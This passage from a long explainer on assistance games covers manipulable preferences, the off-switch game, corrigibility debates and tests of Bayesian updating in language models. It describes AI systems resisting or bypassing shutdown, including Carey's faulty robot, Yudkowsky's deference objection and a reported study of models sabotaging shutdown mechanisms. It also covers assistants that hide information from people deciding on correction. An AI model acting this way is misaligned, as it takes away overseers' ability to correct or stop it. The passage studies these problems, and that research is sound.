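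The paper proposes the last objective in the table, which protects every version of the person. In the kitchen, the tea drinker would accept a mixture only if it had at least five cups of tea for every three of coffee, and the coffee drinker they could become would want at least as much coffee as tea. No mixture satisfies both, so the robot makes no drinks.

The paper compares these objectives with current practice. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the objective in the first row. The usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles the second, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it can resemble the third.

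The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and be glad of afterwards. The same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it. The paper concludes that designers will have to make difficult judgements about influence or accept very cautious systems. It still offers hope, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

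The regret guarantees for repeated assistance games also fail if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this by letting an adversary choose each day's preference after seeing how the pair have played. Suppose the person may want coffee, tea or juice but can signal only with a red or a blue cup. In hindsight, a code that ignored the least frequent drink would have been right at least two-thirds of the time.

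The adversary can keep the pair's expected success at or below one half. The robot can get a drink right more than half the time only if it usually reads some cup colour as a request for that drink. Two colours can do this for only two drinks, so the adversary makes the person want the third. The pair therefore lose at least one-sixth per round on average, however long they play. With ten drinks and nine signals, the loss is at least 0.4 per round. This is a worst case, since real preferences don't change in order to defeat the robot, but a better guarantee would need an assumption about how they do change.

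### Values with no common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. For most people, an extra $100 for staying wouldn't decide the choice, as it would if the two options were exactly equal.

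No utility function can represent this. If it gives the two options different numbers, it implies that the person prefers one of them. If it gives them the same number, it implies that the person prefers staying with the extra $100 to moving. A robot with the noisy-choice model might see the person pick each country half the time, with or without the $100, and conclude that the money is worthless to them. But the person would always choose staying with the $100 over staying without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

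In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) considers this a basic flaw in assistance games. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the utility function the robot is trying to learn does not exist. The robot can be unsure which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that they have none, so no amount of evidence will lead it to that conclusion.

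Spizzirri combines this with two other difficulties. What people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose. A capable system also changes the world in ways that alter what its values mean. For example, an assistant trained to get people's consent might build up their trust because trusting people are easier to assist. They would still say yes, but it would be less clear that they had freely consented. He argues that the usual remedy for each difficulty relies on something that another difficulty rules out. Collecting more data on behaviour, for instance, doesn't help if the behaviour reflects conflicting values. He thinks a robot would have to keep revising its concepts as well as its estimates, but leaves open whether anyone can build such a robot.

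One reply is that a model can be useful without being true. The noisy-choice formula doesn't describe anyone's mind exactly either, but a robot can still use it to make the right drink. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call utility functions "at best, approximate", but accept a single reward scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A reward function is also compact, whereas a list of all someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about new choices. Spizzirri himself accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. The reply therefore works for the kitchen robot, but not for an assistant advising someone whether to emigrate.

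For broader tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping separate scores for separate values. Staying might score 9 for freedom and 3 for security, while moving might score 2 and 8. The extra $100 raises the security score of staying to 3.1, which makes it better than staying without the money but still not comparable with moving. In their model of human decisions, people evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decide, though some pairs of options may remain unranked.

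Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, because the robot must eventually act. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask the person, and he argues that asking about every decision is impractical. But the robot can rank most options by trade-offs the person has already accepted, and leave the choice to them only when their values conflict in a way they haven't settled. This reduces the problem, but the robot still has to recognise those conflicts.

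Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising one person's preferences. They want the people affected to negotiate those standards, partly because people's values differ.

### Several people who want different things

Suppose two housemates share one pot. Ann values coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4, and Ben values coffee at 0.3 and tea at 0.7. A robot that maximises their total reward should make tea, which is worth 1.1 in total against 0.9 for coffee. But if Ann claims that coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0, the reported total for coffee rises to 1.3 and the robot makes coffee. Ann gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.4.

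When a robot serves one person, misleading it only reduces the reward they share. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study what happens when each person wants something different and the robot maximises a combination of their rewards. They call a method *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Using Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting, they show that if people care little about the reward they get while teaching the robot, a deterministic method is straightforward only if one person decides or there are only two possible outcomes. If a third housemate joined Ann and Ben, the household could hold a majority vote between coffee and tea, but if juice were added, a person's best vote could depend on how the others voted.

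Demonstrations are open to the same manipulation. If a robot sets the heating to the average of two requests, and one person asks for 18 degrees, someone who wants 21 can get it by asking for 24. Fickinger and colleagues tested this kind of overshooting against a standard IRL algorithm that pooled two people's paths across a grid. Depending on the partner, the second person did best either by demonstrating honestly or by taking a path that was worse in itself but pulled the robot's estimate towards what they wanted.

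Honest demonstrations may not be enough either. Suppose three people have different favourite drinks: coffee, tea and juice. Each person values their favourite at 0.52, cocoa at 0.48 and the other two drinks at nothing. Cocoa is worth 1.44 in total, and any other drink is worth 0.52. But if everyone always picks their favourite, the robot never learns that anyone likes cocoa. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss can grow in proportion to time, even though a single perfectly rational person would have shown the robot all it needed to know.

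Dishonesty is partly discouraged because demonstrations have consequences for the people who give them. Suppose each person chooses their own drink for T mornings, after which the robot makes one joint choice for everybody. A person's favourite is worth 0.6 to them and their next choice 0.4. Pretending to prefer another drink loses them at least 0.2 each morning, while influencing the joint choice can gain them at most 0.6. If T is more than 30, anyone who pretends on more than a tenth of the mornings does worse than if they had been honest. But if the robot then makes the joint choice for 1,000 mornings, the possible gain is 1,000 times larger, and T must be more than 30,000 for the same argument to hold.

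With three voters, three options and ties broken at random, demonstrating a choice even once, rather than just announcing it, removes the incentive to mislead in one-ninth of all cases. Fickinger and colleagues also design a method that gets people to reveal their whole ranking, by carrying out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before. This could reveal the cocoa, although a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one drink to another. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their preferences through their work if they earn a large enough share of the reward by their own actions. This safeguard weakens as the robot takes over more of the work.

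## Does uncertainty about preferences make a robot accept correction?

Some of what a robot learns about people will be wrong, so people need to be able to stop it. A robot with an ordinary fixed objective has a reason to prevent them from doing so, even if its own survival isn't part of that objective, because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In 2015 Soares and colleagues called an AI system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the first requirement from the other three. Most of the theory about uncertain robots also concerns the first requirement, specifically whether being unsure what a person wants will make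 a robot let that person turn it off.

### The off-switch game

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to recycle a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants them gone, which would make recycling them worth 10, and a 30% chance that the person wants to keep them, which would make it worth −10. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot in this position can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

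Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person lets it continue when the plan is good for them and stops it otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

If U is the plan's value to the person, acting is worth E[U] and waiting for the person to decide is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, waiting is never worse than acting or dropping the plan. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision is useful for the same reason that an answer to a question is worth having when asking has no drawback.

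This result depends on the person choosing based on what is in the pile. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the pile's contents, waiting would be worth only 2. A robot that treats the person as another random part of its environment therefore has no reason to wait.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, either stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

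0.7 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × 10 × p = 7 − 10p.

This is more than 4 only when p is below 0.3. The robot has a 30% chance of being wrong if it acts on its own, so with equal stakes it defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

Even a fairly confident robot can have reason to defer when a mistake would do much more harm than a correct action would do good. Suppose there is only a 3% chance that the person wants the papers, but losing them would then be worth −100 because a passport is among them. If the person doesn't want them, discarding them is worth 10. Acting without waiting is worth 6.7 on average, while waiting for the person's decision is worth 9.7 − 12.7p, where p is the chance that the person errs. The robot should therefore wait if the person errs less than about 24% of the time.

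Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case of a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decision responds strongly to what the plan is worth. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's decisions are unreliable, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

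A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but this lowers the reward. If the person errs 40% of the time, a robot with the correct belief of 0.7 acts and earns 4 on average. A robot built to believe 0.5 calculates that acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1, so it waits, which actually earns 3 on average. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the person and robot did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Creating an incentive to wait reduced their reward more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

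Later papers recast the game in more standard forms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game of incomplete information, in which the plan's value is first drawn at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the learning stage, in which the person first sends the robot a set of comparisons and the robot uses them to estimate the person's utility function before deciding whether to wait.

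If a person sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of their preferences will provably never defer to them. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots with even a rough posterior sometimes did. If consulting the person also carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs, because it expects to learn nothing.

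### Obedience and autonomy

The off switch only lets a person veto a plan. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot may follow or ignore each one. The paper defines the *autonomy advantage* as the expected extra reward from the robot choosing for itself instead of following the order.

Suppose someone wants coffee every morning but, half asleep, orders it only 80% of the time. An obedient robot makes the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that infers the preference behind the orders will eventually make coffee every morning, for an autonomy advantage of 0.2. If the person orders correctly only 60% of the time, the advantage eventually reaches 0.4, but the robot takes longer to learn the preference because each coffee order multiplies the odds that the person wants coffee by only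 1.5 instead of 4.

Milli and colleagues prove that when the robot's model is correct, the best robot does at least as well as an obedient one in every round. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it eventually follows an order only when that order is the best one available, so it performs better while obeying less often.

This changes if the robot's model lacks something the person cares about. Suppose the person wants coffee on workdays and tea at weekends, again ordering correctly 80% of the time, and the robot doesn't distinguish between days. About 63% of the orders are for coffee, so the robot concludes that the person prefers coffee and treats the weekend orders for tea as slips. It is then right five days out of seven, or 71% of the time, so the person would be better off with an obedient robot, which would be right 80% of the time.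 Hadfield-Menell points out in his thesis that a robot with an incomplete preference model can keep making such mistakes forever.

Extra features do much less harm than missing ones. A robot that considers the day of the week when it doesn't matter needs more orders to learn the preference, and obeys more in the meantime. In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with irrelevant features still reached the full autonomy advantage, while robots with missing features could do worse than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

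They also propose a test for missing features. Suppose the robot assumes that a person likes coffee either as strong as possible or as weak as possible, and the person orders medium. No preference the robot can represent makes medium the best choice, so it would never follow that order on its own judgement. The robot can therefore start by obeying every order while checking whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. A robot that ran this test over its first ten orders did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

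The test works with a robot that uses the single θ that makes the orders most probable. A Bayesian robot might reject a sensible first order because of its prior, so a refusal would be harder to interpret. The simpler robot also behaves the same if it assumes the wrong β.

### Errors the robot does not know about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch matters most when something else in the system has gone wrong, and that uncertainty about preferences gives little protection in those cases. In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the first action is worth 2 or 54.

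The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and learns about it from the person's orders. But it prefers the first action under both values, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so whatever the person does, they would be better off without the robot.

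Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. The theorems about deference don't apply because they assume the robot's posterior is correct.

Carey then adds a separate part of the program that forces the robot to shut down whenever the person orders it to. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route where nobody can order it to shut down, the faulty robot takes it and the expected loss returns.

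Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a robot that works correctly shuts down and accomplishes nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by continuing, its behavior depends on tiny differences. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for instance because the button's parts are useful for something else.

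The test with a trial period can fail too. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

He therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), too, uncertainty leads a robot to defer only if the robot is uncertain to the right degree, the person's interventions are reasonably rational, and the robot has no other way to get the same information.

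A robot can be temporarily impossible to correct even when it has the right hypotheses and no incentive to resist, like the literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game.

### When the robot has learned enough

Deference also fades as the robot's belief sharpens. With the original stakes of 10 and −10, the figures are:

| Belief that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
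|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky develops this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. He describes an AI that considers three possible goals, one of which is right, and believes that people know which. Suppose the AI pursuing the right goal is worth 10, the AI pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, and people working without the AI is worth 6. The AI starts pursuing the first goal, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally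 likely. Guessing between them is worth 5 on average, so letting itself be shut down, which is worth 6, looks better.

But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. Even if the delay reduces the result to 9, this is better than being shut down. An AI that expects it can learn this way has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

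Making people harder to learn from doesn't help keep an AI open to correction. A capable AI can learn the right goal by watching people if their behaviour reveals it, and then it no longer needs them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to defer to them. It will average over the goals it can't rule out and pursue that average as if it were a fixed goal.

All this would be harmless if the AI were guaranteed to learn the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so that is all it tries to learn.

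One reply is that a robot with accurate beliefs needs less correction. Vendrov (2022), in *Fully-updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, points out that the AI in Yudkowsky's argument assigns zero probability to the true human utility function. If it assigned that function some probability and its beliefs were accurate, it would resist shutdown only when staying on was better for people by their own standards. Vendrov concludes that the real problems are a prior that excludes the true utility function and competition between developers, who may select systems more for their ability to act than for accurate beliefs.

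The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the post, still thinks the objection is a good one. Many researchers expect that nobody will find a prior and an update rule that lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. They had hoped that corrigibility would make such a rule unnecessary, and the objection shows that uncertainty about utility can't provide that kind of corrigibility. Another commenter asked why anyone who had a good prior would put it straight into a powerful agent when they could first update it on human preferences and inspect the result.

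Christiano also reports that Russell thinks the problem may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that the current best model of human values is always good enough. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics. Vendrov's reply applies only to robots whose hypotheses include the correct reward function. Carey's faulty robot, whose hypotheses don't include it, would become more certain and less correctable as it learned.

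A wide prior delays this point, as Milli and colleagues' advice about extra features suggests, and small probabilities of very bad outcomes delay it further. The robot's ignorance about the world is another reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the person's utility function exactly could still lack some fact about the world and choose a plan the person knows to be disastrous.

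### Choices the robot cannot rank

When a person's preferences are incomplete, a robot has a reason to defer that more data may not remove. Someone who can't rank staying in their country against emigrating may answer differently each time a robot makes them choose. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret such reversals as irrationality. If it concludes that the person errs half the time, waiting in the original off-switch example is worth 2 and acting is worth 4, so the robot decides for the person in cases that only the person can settle.

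Their alternative lets the person answer that neither option is better, and has the robot learn a separate utility function for each value, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. A robot that doesn't assume an exchange rate between freedom and security can't average the two scores into one, as it would average over ordinary uncertainty. It therefore has a reason to leave the choice to the person even when it knows both scores perfectly. This doesn't help when the robot wrongly thinks one option is better in every respect.

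Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown a different kind of priority. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that a robot that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. He also proved that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A fixed penalty for disobedience doesn't solve this problem, because a task worth 101 outweighs a penalty of 100 for ignoring the order to shut down.

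They therefore rank outcomes lexicographically. The robot first checks whether each option respects the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties, so no task, however valuable, can justify disobedience. They call such preferences non-Archimedean because no finite number of small gains on the task can add up to the value of respecting the instruction.

The priority depends on the person's instruction, so the robot has no fixed preference for being on or off. Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a rule is hard to learn from preference data. In practice, designers would have to supply it, and it would have to stop the robot from avoiding the order as well as from ignoring it. Otherwise the robot could bypass the button, as Carey's does.

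They motivate the proposal with a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over users' instructions.

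### When the robot knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

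| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell whether it has old or new code. They should refuse if they have version 1.0 and approve if they have version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should sometimes bypass the off switch.

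Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the person knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In an example with three operating systems, showing the person the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3. But the best plan now has the assistant run one type of code without asking, so that when it does wait, the person knows the code is the other type.

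More communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant in the first example can say which code it has, the person can approve exactly the two good combinations, and always waiting is worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. These results assume that asking does not lower the payoff and that the assistant and the person interact only once.

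An assistant that knows more can also affect what the person sees before deciding. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* defines interference as choosing an action that leaves the person less informed when an otherwise equivalent action would not. It proves that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when the assistant's policy is considered as a whole, although the person may have to communicate through an unnatural code. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities by allowing for what the assistant hides.

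Real users seldom know an assistant's policy that well. If a noisily rational person makes more mistakes when given all the details than when given only some, the assistant may hide some details to make the decision easier. The person can still switch the assistant off, but the assistant has chosen the information they use to decide whether to do so.

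## Do language models update their beliefs about users rationally?

Unlike the robots in the theory, a language model doesn't keep an explicit probability for every value of θ. Researchers have to infer its "belief" about a user from its recommendations, from the probabilities it states when asked, or from measurements of its internal activity, and these methods don't always give the same result.

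### A test with a known answer

Researchers can check whether a model learns as a Bayesian would only if they know the users' preferences and the problem is small enough to compute the ideal posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking. Each simulated user has a strong, weak or no preference for high or low values of departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which gives 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

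They compare it with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Suppose the user picks a direct flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750 over slower, cheaper flights with stops. The user may care about the duration or about the stops. The Bayesian Assistant keeps both possibilities open until a later choice distinguishes between them.

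| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so several models learned almost nothing from four more rounds. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the test to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a reasonable prior, but a model should revise it when a user keeps choosing expensive flights.

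These models date from 2024 and 2025. The GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 families, in use in late 2026, are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence about how a current assistant would perform.

### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on conversations with the simulated users. One version of each model imitated an oracle that always recommended the right flight, and the other imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. They call this second method *Bayesian teaching*. The table gives final-round accuracy before training, after oracle teaching and after Bayesian teaching.

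| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76% | 37 / 53 / 66% | 54 / 61 / 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75% | 41 / 56 / 65% | 59 / 63 / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68% | 36 / 48 / 59% | 43 / 66 / 69% |

Models learned more from imitating the Bayesian Assistant, whose guesses were sometimes wrong, than from imitating an oracle that always gave the right answer. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user wants, so a model that imitates the oracle learns to be confident without evidence. The Bayesian Assistant always makes the best guess it can from the evidence so far, and Qiu and colleagues expected that imitating it would teach a model to stay uncertain and keep adjusting.

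The models had trained only on flights, so the other two columns measure how well their training transfers to other tasks. Transfer to the shopping task is more impressive because the task uses real products with long descriptions, and its range of possible preferences is too large to specify an exact Bayesian solution easily.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people as users. The original models did well with them from the start, because most people have predictable tastes, such as liking low prices, but these models didn't improve over the rounds, while the trained models did. Every assistant was less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. With the human users, the models trained by Bayesian teaching did better than the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian Assistant judges each reward function by whether it fits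 the user's choice, so it takes a careless choice too seriously, as does a robot that sets β too high.

### What lies behind the recommendation

A model can give the Bayesian answer without computing it in a Bayesian way, because many beliefs lead to the same recommendation. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They divided the ideal calculation into three layers: a belief about the user's preferences, a policy that gives each flight a probability, and the final choice. They then set four increasingly strict requirements.

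| Requirement | Measure | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like a Bayesian | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Represents the right belief | Divergence from the ideal posterior (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Acts on that belief | Correct response when researchers alter the belief | 77% | 52% |
| Turns the belief into a choice correctly | Agreement gained by calculating the choice exactly | 2 points | 9 points |

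In the first test, which covers behaviour, changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model trained by Bayesian teaching was wrong, it favoured the Bayesian Assistant's second choice, to which it gave an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the worst flight.

For the second test, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple statistical formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes could recover an approximate belief about the user from the middle layers of both trained models. The third test checked whether this information affects the model's answers, since a model can contain information it doesn't use. The researchers averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as low prices. They then blended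 this average into the model's activity in other conversations and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the new belief required it.

The model trained by Bayesian teaching usually responded correctly, while a random disturbance of the same size barely changed its answers. The model trained by oracle teaching scored close to chance. Giving it the other model's beliefs raised its score only from 52% to 61%, so better beliefs alone were not enough for it to match the other model.

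In the last test, the researchers fed the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. This hardly improved the choices of the model trained by Bayesian teaching, which was already using its beliefs well. Its remaining errors therefore seem to come mostly from imperfect beliefs. The researchers conclude that it is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

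The model also doesn't seem to carry a posterior from one round to the next, as the formula does. Its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers left only the internal routes suited to round-by-round updating, and to 68% when they left only those suited to gathering all the evidence at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same advantage for Bayesian teaching in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but all three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

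### Do the model's own probabilities fit together?

Outside tasks like flight booking, nobody can compute the right posterior, but researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, give the example of a speaker whose favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and who says they prefer reading social observers. If the model makes that remark three times as probable from an Austen reader, hearing it should triple the odds of Austen. In general, for two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

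expected update = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between a model's actual belief updates and those Bayes' theorem predicts. Imran and colleagues used 6,460 cases to test models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

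A high correlation doesn't guarantee updates of the right size, and every model updated too little. Even the largest Qwen model's updates averaged about 0.48 times the size they should have been, so evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplied them by about three. None of these models had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The measure also can't detect a bad observation model, because it takes the language model's own likelihoods as given.

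Bayes' rule implies two other checks. A model's beliefs should obey conservation of expected evidence, and the order of independent observations shouldn't affect them. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, reports that language models only partly pass such tests and that the order of examples affects their predictions.

### Long conversations

An assistant that serves someone for months has to keep updating its beliefs about them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured how coherence changes over repeated games in which a model has to infer something hidden about its opponents. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are larger than most of the models above but well behind the leading systems of late 2026. By round 10 of a simple two-choice game, the coherence of the beliefs decoded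 from the models' internal activity had fallen below half its initial value. In a card game and a word game, this happened by the third turn.

Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. The opponent's first and latest moves were also more accessible in its internal activity than the moves in between. The study didn't test beliefs about users, but if the same happens with them, an assistant could be too slow to revise its first impression of someone.

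The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of the two-choice games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own decoded belief. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate a user's flight preferences on a scale, and found that recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than those the models gave directly. REVOIR, the assistant that weighs each question before asking it, also calculates its choices from explicit probabilities.

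Language models also make a more obvious error in long conversations, suggesting hypotheses that earlier answers have ruled out. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found that even GPT-4o did this regularly when asked for hypotheses that fitted the conversation so far. It also settled on a few hypotheses too soon, and both problems grew worse as the conversation went on.

BED-LLM makes the model check each hypothesis separately against every earlier answer. It discards hypotheses that make any answer too improbable and treats the rest as equally likely. This is a crude form of Bayes' rule in which each likelihood is either zero or one. The method then picks the question with the greatest information gain.

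The researchers tested BED-LLM on the guessing game 20 Questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B. When guessing animals, GPT-4o succeeded 93% of the time with the full method and 25% without the check. The same model could therefore recognise contradictions that it failed to avoid when suggesting hypotheses. In a second test, the models asked 200 simulated users five questions each about their taste in films. BED-LLM's recommendations again scored higher, but the gain was smaller because few answers about taste rule anything out completely.

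### Sycophancy as over-updating

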